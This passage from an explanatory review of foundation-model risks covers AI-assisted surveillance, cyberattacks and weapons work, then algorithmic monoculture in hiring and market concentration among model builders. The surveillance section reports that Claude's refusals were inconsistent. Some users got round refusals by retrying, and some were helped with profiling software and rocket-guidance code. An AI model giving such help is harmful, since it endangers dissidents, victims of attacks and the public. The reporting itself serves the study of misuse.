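Earlier fake-nude tools usually left the abuser to find a place to publish the image, whereas Grok posted it straight to a large social network. As with the July posts, the companies behind Grok could have switched the feature off on the first day. Victims could report an image but could not delete the copies that other people had saved.

### Surveillance

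Governments can often collect far more information than their staff can read. Phone records, social media posts and informers' reports are of little use until somebody translates them, connects them and decides who matters. The shortage of people to do this work has protected many dissidents who were not important enough to justify an analyst's time.

Several cases in Anthropic's report suggest that this protection is weakening. In one, an operation in China compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. The files recorded birth dates, scandals and anything else that might give the state leverage over them. According to Anthropic, a single office using an AI assistant produced thousands of investigations a month, work that had once occupied many teams of analysts. The targets included private citizens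 as well as senior religious leaders.

Models can also help people run such operations in languages they don't know. A Chinese operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to approach people in Syria over several days and offer them money for information about Uyghur military units. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. The operator had also collected conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and had Claude pick out people who might be open to an approach because they were short of money or separated from their families. Some had relatives in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region, whom the Chinese authorities could threaten. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

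In Mali, a single consultant used Claude in place of engineers to build a system for the state intelligence service that covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The system can produce a file on any phone number, and the consultant had the check for a court order removed from that part of the software. Even a very accurate system would be dangerous at this size, because if it wrongly marked one SIM card in a thousand as suspicious, it would flag 25,000 of them. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the ban did not turn off the finished system, which runs on the government's own computers with a local model.

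Two linked units in Iran used Claude for surveillance. One used it to analyse 155,216 Twitter posts and pick out 39 opposition accounts. That unit belonged to an organisation that claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. The other had Claude build a browser extension, disguised as a guide to prayer times, that collected the identities of social media users.

In all these cases, the attackers supplied power over people, which a model can't provide. A language model can't order a phone company to hand over its customers' calls or summon anyone to a police station. An ordinary stalker can't do these things either, although a model could still help one search through what the victim has made public. Governments that already have data and police but lack staff therefore benefit most.

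Claude's refusals were inconsistent. It refused to prepare a weekly report on unrest for a Chinese user linked to a police academy, but the user tried again and obtained guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean intercepting their petitions, questioning them or watching their movements. Claude also refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but it helped with much of their software, partly because a database of suspects looks much like a database of patients or customers.

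### Cyberattacks in 2026

Researchers in 2021 wrote little about using foundation models for cyberattacks. The security chapter by Bommasani and colleagues mostly covered attacks on the models themselves, and Weidinger and colleagues listed malicious code as one of 21 risks. This was reasonable at the time, because models could write short pieces of code, but an intruder has to find a weakness, get in, reach other machines and locate something worth stealing, and must change the plan whenever a step fails.

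AI agents can now do much of this. Anthropic reports that in most of the cyber operations it chose to describe, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

Some of the cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it. In one attack, they went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they collected login data for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records.

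A Russian espionage group also saved time by having AI agents rebuild its malicious software. Attackers have to keep rebuilding their tools because security products recognise malicious software they have seen before. The group's targets included more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and it stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government body in North Africa. Anthropic argues that quick, automatic rebuilding shifts the burden back to defenders, at least in theory.

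On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined freely available software, originally made for organisations to test their own defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. These systems worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people without such tools, and they cost little to run on many targets at once.

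The NCSC also said that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and gained no new abilities from the tools, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. But many organisations do not follow good practice, and an agent can find in minutes a forgotten password or unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects the change to be in the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks rather than in what attackers want.

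It is unclear how much total harm has increased. Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that experts in early November had not yet seen exploitation grow in line with the number of flaws being discovered. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had received more than a thousand security fixes in one month. This may be consistent with the later finding, because attacks that use AI can become more common by replacing attacks that people would have carried out by hand, and they can exploit old, neglected weaknesses rather than newly discovered ones.

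Attackers' agents also generate a lot of conspicuous activity on a network, so defenders who are looking can detect them easily. The NCSC warned that future tools might be less conspicuous. One of its technology chiefs expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automatic defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

### What the strongest models can do

The models available to most criminals are weaker than the best ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the strongest models on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practice attacks. In April 2026, a model completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company for the first time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

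AISI had spent five months on the new range and expected it to last much longer than it did, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The results for three OpenAI models were:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
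| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Both successful models cost between $10 and $11 an hour to run. The newer one cost less overall because it finished sooner, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired tools when the existing ones did not work, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence, although a true success rate of around 80% could still produce that result reasonably often.

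The test was easier than a real attack in some important ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public would not get the same help. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The missing defenders matter most, because a security team that noticed an intruder in the first few hours could stop a 15-hour attack. The attacks the NCSC has seen so far were easy to notice.

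GPT-6 Astra also has clear limits on real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes the AI security company's test, in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra improved at every level except elite, the highest, where neither model solved anything. Both models did better on "hard" challenges than on "medium" ones, so the labels are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge will be for a model. The elite challenges may not remain unsolved for long, since results on the AISI range went from no successes to complete success within one generation of models.

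The NCSC found nothing novel in real attacks, while AISI watched models do original security research. Both findings are credible because they concern different models and different users. In autumn 2026, criminals mostly had open models, or commercial ones with safeguards. If open models reach the level of GPT-6.2 Astra, criminals will have that ability without the safeguards. This risk is one of the main considerations in deciding whether to release a model's weights. Organisations have until then to fix the weaknesses that an agent can already find.

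### Weapons and the measurement of uplift

For weapons, the central question is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Researchers call this uplift and measure it by comparing two groups:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

If 30% of people complete a task with a model and 20% complete it without one, the uplift is 10 percentage points. The comparison group matters because much information is already available in libraries and on the internet. A model that explains a laboratory technique perfectly gives no uplift to someone who could learn it equally well from a video.

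Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked with a harmless virus on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions and no human teachers. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety classifiers, which would normally block dangerous requests, were off.

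The main measure was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed it, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Four people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five without, so the measured uplift was slightly negative, but the difference could easily be due to chance. People with models did better at growing cells and succeeded about six days sooner on average. The improvement in success was statistically significant only among those who attended at least 35 sessions.

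The models gave good step-by-step instructions but were often wrong about DNA sequences and required materials, and beginners struggled to spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Handling cells without contaminating them is partly a physical skill, and watching somebody do it may teach more than reading about it. During the trial, people with access to models came to think them less useful, while people without access increasingly believed that a model would have helped.

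The trial found no significant effect, but so few people finished that it could have missed a substantial one. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups' completion rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with models cutting the rate to about 1.6% or raising it to about 17%. Hong and colleagues had assumed when planning the trial that 18.8% would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. At the success rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

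Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that assistance multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. The range still makes a very large effect on the average task unlikely for those models and users.

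The trial is much weaker evidence about later models. Participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the trial ended. A model that made fewer mistakes with DNA sequences might have removed one of the main obstacles. Participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never showed a model a picture of their work. As people get used to consulting models all day, they might also get more out of them. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

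The trial also left out some difficulties that a real attacker would face. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, combine the tasks into one continuous project, or avoid attention. A chatbot can do little about a shortage of equipment. The low success rate is therefore reassuring about untrained people working alone in 2025, but less so about trained scientists, who already have the hands-on skill and can tell when a model is wrong.

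### Weapons programmes that already have experts

The weapons cases in Anthropic's report mostly involve people of the second kind. In northern Yemen, a group that already had rockets and engineering knowledge used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software. Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to work out why. In Russia, a small freelance team used Claude to build software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of its code onto real circuit boards.

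Claude saved these groups programming time, but uplift can't be calculated without a comparison group. Without Claude, the Yemeni group might have hired programmers, used another model or given up. It remained hard to make the weapon work in the physical world, where a failed test uses up a rocket.

The biological cases are even harder to judge, because Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. The scientists' work may not have been misuse under the definition Bommasani and colleagues used. One researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such work could help health authorities recognise a dangerous strain early, or help somebody create one. Filters on the company's stronger models limited the researcher to its weakest ones, whose help Anthropic judged mainly clerical. In another case, its newer model Opus 5 took about an hour to draft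 a whole grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The filters allowed this because the stated aim was to make a virus weaker.

Anthropic says tests clearly showed that its 2025 models were far from able to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research. It can no longer give that assurance for its current models. It has added stricter filters as a precaution, but it concludes that a filter can't reliably distinguish a drug developer from a weapons developer when both ask the same expert question. It proposes reserving the most advanced biological help for users whose identity and institution it has checked, though a state laboratory with respectable credentials might still pass the check.

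## Shared failures when many systems rely on one model

Unlike fraud, spying and cyberattacks, a shared failure can happen without anyone meaning harm. Suppose few of the CVs in a model's training text came from people who changed careers late, and the model scores such CVs too low. The builder did not intend this, and the employers who use the model do not know about it. A 50-year-old who has retrained as a bookkeeper may then miss out on interviews at one firm after another because they all use the same model.

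The flaw can reach all these firms because adapting the model often doesn't remove it. A prompt does not alter the model, and fine-tuning may not correct a flaw that its training examples don't expose. Many employers also buy the same hiring software. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) noted in *Picking on the Same Person* that 700 companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100, relied on a single vendor, HireVue. Researchers call such reliance algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

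### Three employers and one model

Imagine three employers that each reject 20% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three reject the same person is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If they all use one model with the same cut-off, anyone who fails at the first employer also fails at the other two, so 20% of applicants get nothing. For 1,000 applicants, the results are:

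| Employers that accept the applicant | Independent decisions | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 512 | 800 |
| Two | 384 | 0 |
| One | 96 | 0 |
| None | 8 | 200 |

Each employer accepts 800 people in both cases, so an auditor who checks one employer at a time will see no difference. *Picking on the Same Person* introduced a measure that does reveal it. The paper uses "outcome homogenization" for the tendency of the same people to get bad results from every decision-maker, and measures it as:

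homogenization = share of people who fail everywhere ÷ product of the individual failure rates

In the example, this is 0.2 ÷ 0.008, or 25. A value of 1 means that people fail everywhere as often as they would if the decisions were independent.

The ratio can be misleading on its own. If the employers shared a model that rejected only 2% of applicants, the ratio would be 2,500, although far fewer people would be shut out. A high ratio doesn't prove unfairness either, because three careful human recruiters would all reject an applicant for a lawyer's job who had not passed the bar exam.

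### Whether shared parts cause shared failures

Employers rarely share an entire hiring system, but their systems may share training data or a foundation model. Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing these components is enough to make systems fail the same people.

To test the effect of shared training data, the researchers trained separate models to predict different facts about the same people, such as whether somebody in US census data had a job or health insurance. Models trained on the same records generally failed more of the same people than models that were each trained on different records from the same collection. The two sets of models had nearly identical error rates, so accuracy figures alone would not have shown the problem. Comparisons between racial groups also showed little of it, because the failures fell on particular individuals within each group.

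The results for foundation models were mixed. The team adapted versions of CLIP, OpenAI's image model, to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, and compared them with models trained only on those photographs. The versions of CLIP failed together less often than the other models, contrary to the team's expectation. The team suspects that CLIP's much broader training kept its versions from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs.

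In both image and text experiments, adding a simple classifier to an unchanged foundation model led to more shared failures than fine-tuning the whole model. But in the text experiments, a method that left 99.92% of the parameters unchanged produced about as many shared failures as full fine-tuning, so the number of parameters two systems share is a poor guide to how often they fail together.

### Failures in commercial products

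*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) looked for shared failures in products that companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon offered between 2020 and 2022. The products identified emotions in faces, recognised spoken commands, or classified text as positive or negative. On one collection of 15,300 faces, three competing products got 28%, 34% and 39% wrong. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 3.8% of the faces. They all failed on 15.2%, about four times as many.

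The same pattern appeared in all eleven test datasets, and improvements to the products did little to change it. When one product improved, on average only 10% of its gains came from cases that both its rivals also got wrong, although these made up 27% of the cases where it could have improved. Most of the benefit went to people who could already have switched to a product that worked.

To explain the overlap solely by some cases being harder for any system, the team had to assume that about a quarter of cases had roughly 3.5 times the average error rate. They could not test whether shared data or models were responsible because the companies disclosed too little about how they built the products.

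People also make the same mistakes as one another. On 656 photographs of skin lesions, the results of two dermatologists overlapped even more than those of two AI models. However, the models' shared failures varied with skin colour. The models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often on the darkest skin than they would have if their errors were independent, and 1.5 points less often on the lightest. The dermatologists' shared failures showed no significant difference by skin colour.

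### Correlated errors in language models

Those products are older than today's chatbots, and an employer can now choose among hundreds of language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether different models give independent answers. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

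| Test | Average agreement when both are wrong | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 71 models, 14,042 questions | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models, 12,032 questions | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some of this agreement may be harmless, since an accurate model that gets a question wrong is likely to pick the most plausible wrong answer.

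The overlap in errors also weakens the common safeguard of using one model to check another's work. In tests by Kim and colleagues, the checking model overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

The team had 20 language models rate 60 real CVs, then simulated a market in which each firm interviews its top-rated quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If they all used the same model, 75% would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

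Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. The hiring test also used only models from 2024 or earlier. Accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, so newer models may share more of them, but the test didn't include any.

### A better algorithm that makes every firm worse off

Monoculture can hurt employers as well as applicants. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate still available. The recruiters at the two firms are equally accurate and make independent errors, while the algorithm is more accurate than either firm's recruiters.

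They proved that, under fairly general conditions, there is an algorithm of this kind that each firm will prefer to use, whatever its rival does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it. This resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone's journey because each driver has a reason to take it.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose that three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking 0.5 times as likely if recruiters produce it, and 0.46 times as likely if the algorithm does. The recruiters then put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The average value of the person a firm hires is:

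| | Rival uses its own recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiters | 2.241 | 2.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 2.277 | 2.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whichever method its rival uses. Both therefore adopt it and end up with 2.236 each, when they could have had 2.241 with separate rankings. With a shared ranking, the firm that chooses second has to take the runner-up from a list that may be wrong. It does better with separate rankings because it gets an independent assessment of the remaining candidates, and because its rival, choosing less accurately, is more likely to have left the best one.

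The loss in this example is only about 0.25%, and a much more accurate algorithm would make both firms better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how large such losses can be in its own model of a hiring market, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in that market. The paradox is therefore a good reason not to assume that a more accurate tool improves hiring overall, but it is weak evidence of serious economic damage.

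### When arbitrary exclusion becomes a wrong

Applicants can suffer even if employers lose little. Suppose a hiring filter marks down CVs laid out in two columns, though layout has nothing to do with how well someone would do the job. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2021) argue that a single arbitrary decision does not necessarily wrong the applicant, because people are not entitled to any particular job and other employers may use different criteria. They argue that the moral problem arises when many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, because an arbitrary rule can then shut a person out everywhere.

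*Picking on the Same Person* gives a reason why the number of rejections matters morally, based on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's view that people in a just society must be able to relate to one another as equals. Someone who loses one job opportunity can still do this, but a person rejected by every employer, college or bank may be unable to choose an occupation, develop their talents or take part in society on equal terms.

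Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that monoculture need not exclude more people. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. When firms share a ranking, the first can hire the top applicant and the second can hire the runner-up. In the example of the three employers, the number of places isn't fixed because each employer can accept everyone above a cut-off, so the example describes interviews better than jobs. An interview that doesn't lead to a job may give an applicant practice or confidence, but often little else.

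The simulations by Kim and colleagues support part of this objection. When each firm could hire only one person, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better on average if all firms used the same model. The strongest applicants received several offers and could choose among them. A shared model also reduced the advantage of having time to apply widely. Applying to 30 firms instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job, compared with a sevenfold increase when firms chose at random.

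The objection works well for jobs but less well where supply is not fixed. If every voice assistant fails to understand one person's accent, nobody else gains a working assistant as a result. Likewise, misdiagnosing one patient does not give another patient a correct diagnosis.

Even for jobs, it matters which ten people are left out. Hedden and Raghavan accept that several independent algorithms would select better candidates overall than one equally accurate algorithm. More of the people left out by the single algorithm would therefore be left out by mistake, which is close to Creel and Hellman's worry. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a single algorithm may be easier to check for discrimination, and that real algorithms are far from independent.

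### Sameness in generated text

Language models may also give many people the same ideas. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025) collected 26,000 real requests that have no single right answer, such as requests for a slogan or a story. They had each model answer 100 of these requests 50 times each. To compare answers, they used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers and score how similar two lists were, with 1 as the highest possible score.

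When a model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models gave the same motto for a social media page about success: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." When asked for a metaphor about time, models mostly wrote that time is a river.

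Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that these scores exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues had used answers to unrelated requests, which score about 0.11, as a reference point. But two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ, as when one metaphor compares time to a river and another compares it to a thief. Such pairs typically score about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them score above 0.8.

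Even after this correction, pairs of answers in the original study were two to three times as likely to exceed 0.8 as pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave 15 newer models a similar request, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so it is a poor example of what models usually do.

It is harder to say whether people's answers would vary more, since "time is a river" is also one of the oldest human metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers for comparison but discarded them because they suspected that most had come from language models. Kim and colleagues cite a separate study of creative tasks that found models' answers much more alike than people's.

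The loss of variety probably comes partly from the training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reports that this training is the cause earlier research identifies most consistently. The loss may also worsen as the more uniform text that people write with models becomes training data.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) examined code from data-analysis competitions and found that AI assistants seemed to be standardising programmers' style but not their approach to the problem. For example, it became much more common to start random-number generators from 42, the joke answer to the meaning of life in Douglas Adams's novel.

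### More models, different prompts and lotteries

Using several models instead of one can reduce shared failures. In the simulated job market, it cut the share of applicants without an interview from 75% to about 20%, still far above the 0.3% that independent decisions would give. Variety can also reduce accuracy. Firms in the simulation made the best hires when they used the newest models, although those models' errors overlapped more than those of models chosen at random.

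Another option is to combine several models' scores into one. Hedden and Raghavan simulated markets with 1,000 candidates and found that firms hired best when they all used the average of many independent estimates. Firms did almost as well when each used its own estimate, and worst when they all shared a single one. But real models' errors are correlated, so averaging their scores would help less. A combined score is also still a monoculture, so anyone it wrongly ranks at the bottom will be at the bottom for every firm.

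Users can try to make generated text more varied by changing the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five new wordings, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. This persona increased variety the most on several measures. With the best wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% of classifiable answers to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, many more answers could not be classified, and the team did not test the quality of the metaphors. A persona may therefore produce more varied language without many new ideas.

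Financial incentives may not be enough to make models choose differently from one another. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites an experiment in which language models kept making similar choices even when they earned more by differing, while people adapted. In the paper's own simulation of a freight market, the models began in extreme agreement about which carriers to hire, but whether this lasted depended on the market's rules. Giving each writer a separate assistant may also preserve differences that a shared one would erase. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when this happens.

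Creel's preferred remedy for hiring is for each firm to make its decisions partly random. Suppose each of the three employers that share a model interviews a random quarter of the applicants it would have rejected and randomly drops the same number of those it would have accepted. Each still rejects 20% of applicants, but the share rejected by all three falls from 20% to about 8.5%. However, some applicants with high scores lose an interview to applicants with lower ones.

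Whether that is fair depends on how well the scores measure ability. A lottery among equally qualified applicants is easy to defend, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires one when some applicants are clearly better. An employer could limit the lottery to people near the cut-off, where small differences in score are weak evidence of ability. The employer would lose fewer strong applicants that way, but it would not help the retrained bookkeeper if the model's mistake had put her at the bottom of the list.

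Hedden and Raghavan see more promise in using chance or uncertainty to learn about candidates. If the first few recruiters scroll past a candidate's profile, a hiring platform may stop showing it and never find out that the candidate was good. The platform could rank people higher when it knows little about them. A study of a Fortune 500 company's hiring data found that this approach selected a more diverse group than choosing the candidates with the highest predicted scores. Recruiters may resist it, though, because each wants the best candidate today and has little reason to take a risk that mainly helps the platform's future customers.

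## Concentration of power among model builders

Employers and writers rely on the same few models partly because few organisations can afford to build the best ones. This concentration can affect prices and choice, and it can let a few companies set the terms on which hospitals, armies and government offices use AI.

### The argument from 2021

Bommasani and colleagues observed that GPT-3 was largely an experiment in scale. OpenAI had made large gains by increasing the model's size, data and training time, without major new design ideas. Scale is expensive, so if it continued to matter, only well-funded start-ups, technology giants and governments would be able to build competitive models. The paper compares this with defence and semiconductor manufacturing, where the capital required leaves room for very few firms.

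The leaders would then find it easier to stay ahead. Companies that already collect a lot of data have an advantage in training, and they might license their models on condition that they receive data from every adapted system. Credit scoring already works this way, with central data brokers receiving information whenever a lender uses their products to vet an applicant, and borrowers have little choice about taking part. Bommasani and colleagues expected the barrier to entry to keep rising until even start-ups struggled to compete.

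They also expected harm outside the market. Universities would lose the ability to do some kinds of research. Builders would neglect people who could not pay, much as drug companies have little incentive to develop malaria treatments. When government agencies adopted foundation models, suppliers could take over decisions about public services from officials, and citizens would find those decisions harder to challenge. Many agencies also lack the expertise to judge the models they buy.

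### The cost of staying in front

An outside estimate cited by Bommasani and colleagues put the cost of training GPT-3 at over $4.6 million. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) calculated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027.

Growth since then seems to have been a little slower. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses data up to July 2026, finds that the most expensive run costs roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 did in 2023. Costs have therefore about doubled each year, whereas at 2.4 times a year they would have risen 18-fold. The most expensive runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

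A newcomer with that much money would still need far more, because the final training run is a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training of released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and other research. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

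Competitors don't have to repeat all of a leading builder's experiments. If most of the money goes on those experiments, a competitor that learns what works from the leader can get similar results for much less. High costs then protect the builder's lead only until others learn its methods.

### Who owns the computing power

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Joining them is expensive, because a data centre that draws one gigawatt costs about $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and building that much capacity would cost about $72 billion at the same price.

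OpenAI does not own most of that equipment, and neither does Anthropic own most of what it uses. They rent it from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading builders were using in December 2025, expressed as the equivalent number of Nvidia's H100 chips:

| Builder | Estimated use (H100 chips) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
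| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (maker of Grok) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Renting computing power makes some builders dependent on their competitors. Google supplies it to Anthropic while selling its own Gemini models, and Anthropic has agreed to rent an entire data centre from the makers of Grok. By October 2026 Anthropic had promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and it owes much of that no matter how little its customers use Claude. Kahn points out that many of those customers can leave with little or no notice. A fall in demand would therefore hurt Anthropic badly, while its suppliers would still be owed money.

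Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five leading builders together were probably still using less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran other kinds of AI, such as systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media, or served smaller builders.

Computing power could become concentrated quickly. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs every year, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, reaching about 40% in two and a half years and 80% in five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration rather than a forecast, since chip production and finance may not allow such growth to continue.

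### Revenue and market shares

Revenue has gone to the leading developers much as the 2021 argument predicted. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a year) rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI (2026). Anthropic earned $16.28 billion in the first half of the year and spent the equivalent of about 60% of that on computing for research. Revenue from today's customers therefore helps pay for the next model, although investors also contribute.

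It is harder to tell whether data flows back in the same way. Builders disclose little about their training data, and even those that publish their models' parameters usually withhold it. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Outsiders therefore can't work out how much a builder gains from its users' conversations.

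Economists often summarise how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). They square each firm's percentage share and add the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Four firms with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% score 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Squaring gives large firms more weight, so a market with one giant and many small firms scores higher than one with the same number of equal firms. US merger guidelines issued in 2023 treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

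A concentration index for foundation models would need comparable market shares, and the published revenue figures do not provide them. When a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue, while OpenAI records only its own part of some such sales. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explains that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion by its own method and about $70 billion by a method meant to match Anthropic's. Bloomberg put Anthropic's figure for July at $65 billion. OpenAI would have 43% of the two companies' combined revenue on the first figure and 52% on the second, so the accounting method can change which company appears larger.

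The choice of what to count matters even more for Chinese builders. Their models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, rose from around 20% in June 2025 to 48% a year later, according to Bloomberg figures cited by the asset manager Evli (2026). Yet China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. OpenRouter's customers can easily switch to a cheaper model, and its traffic leaves out people who use a builder's service directly, so neither figure is a good estimate of the whole market.

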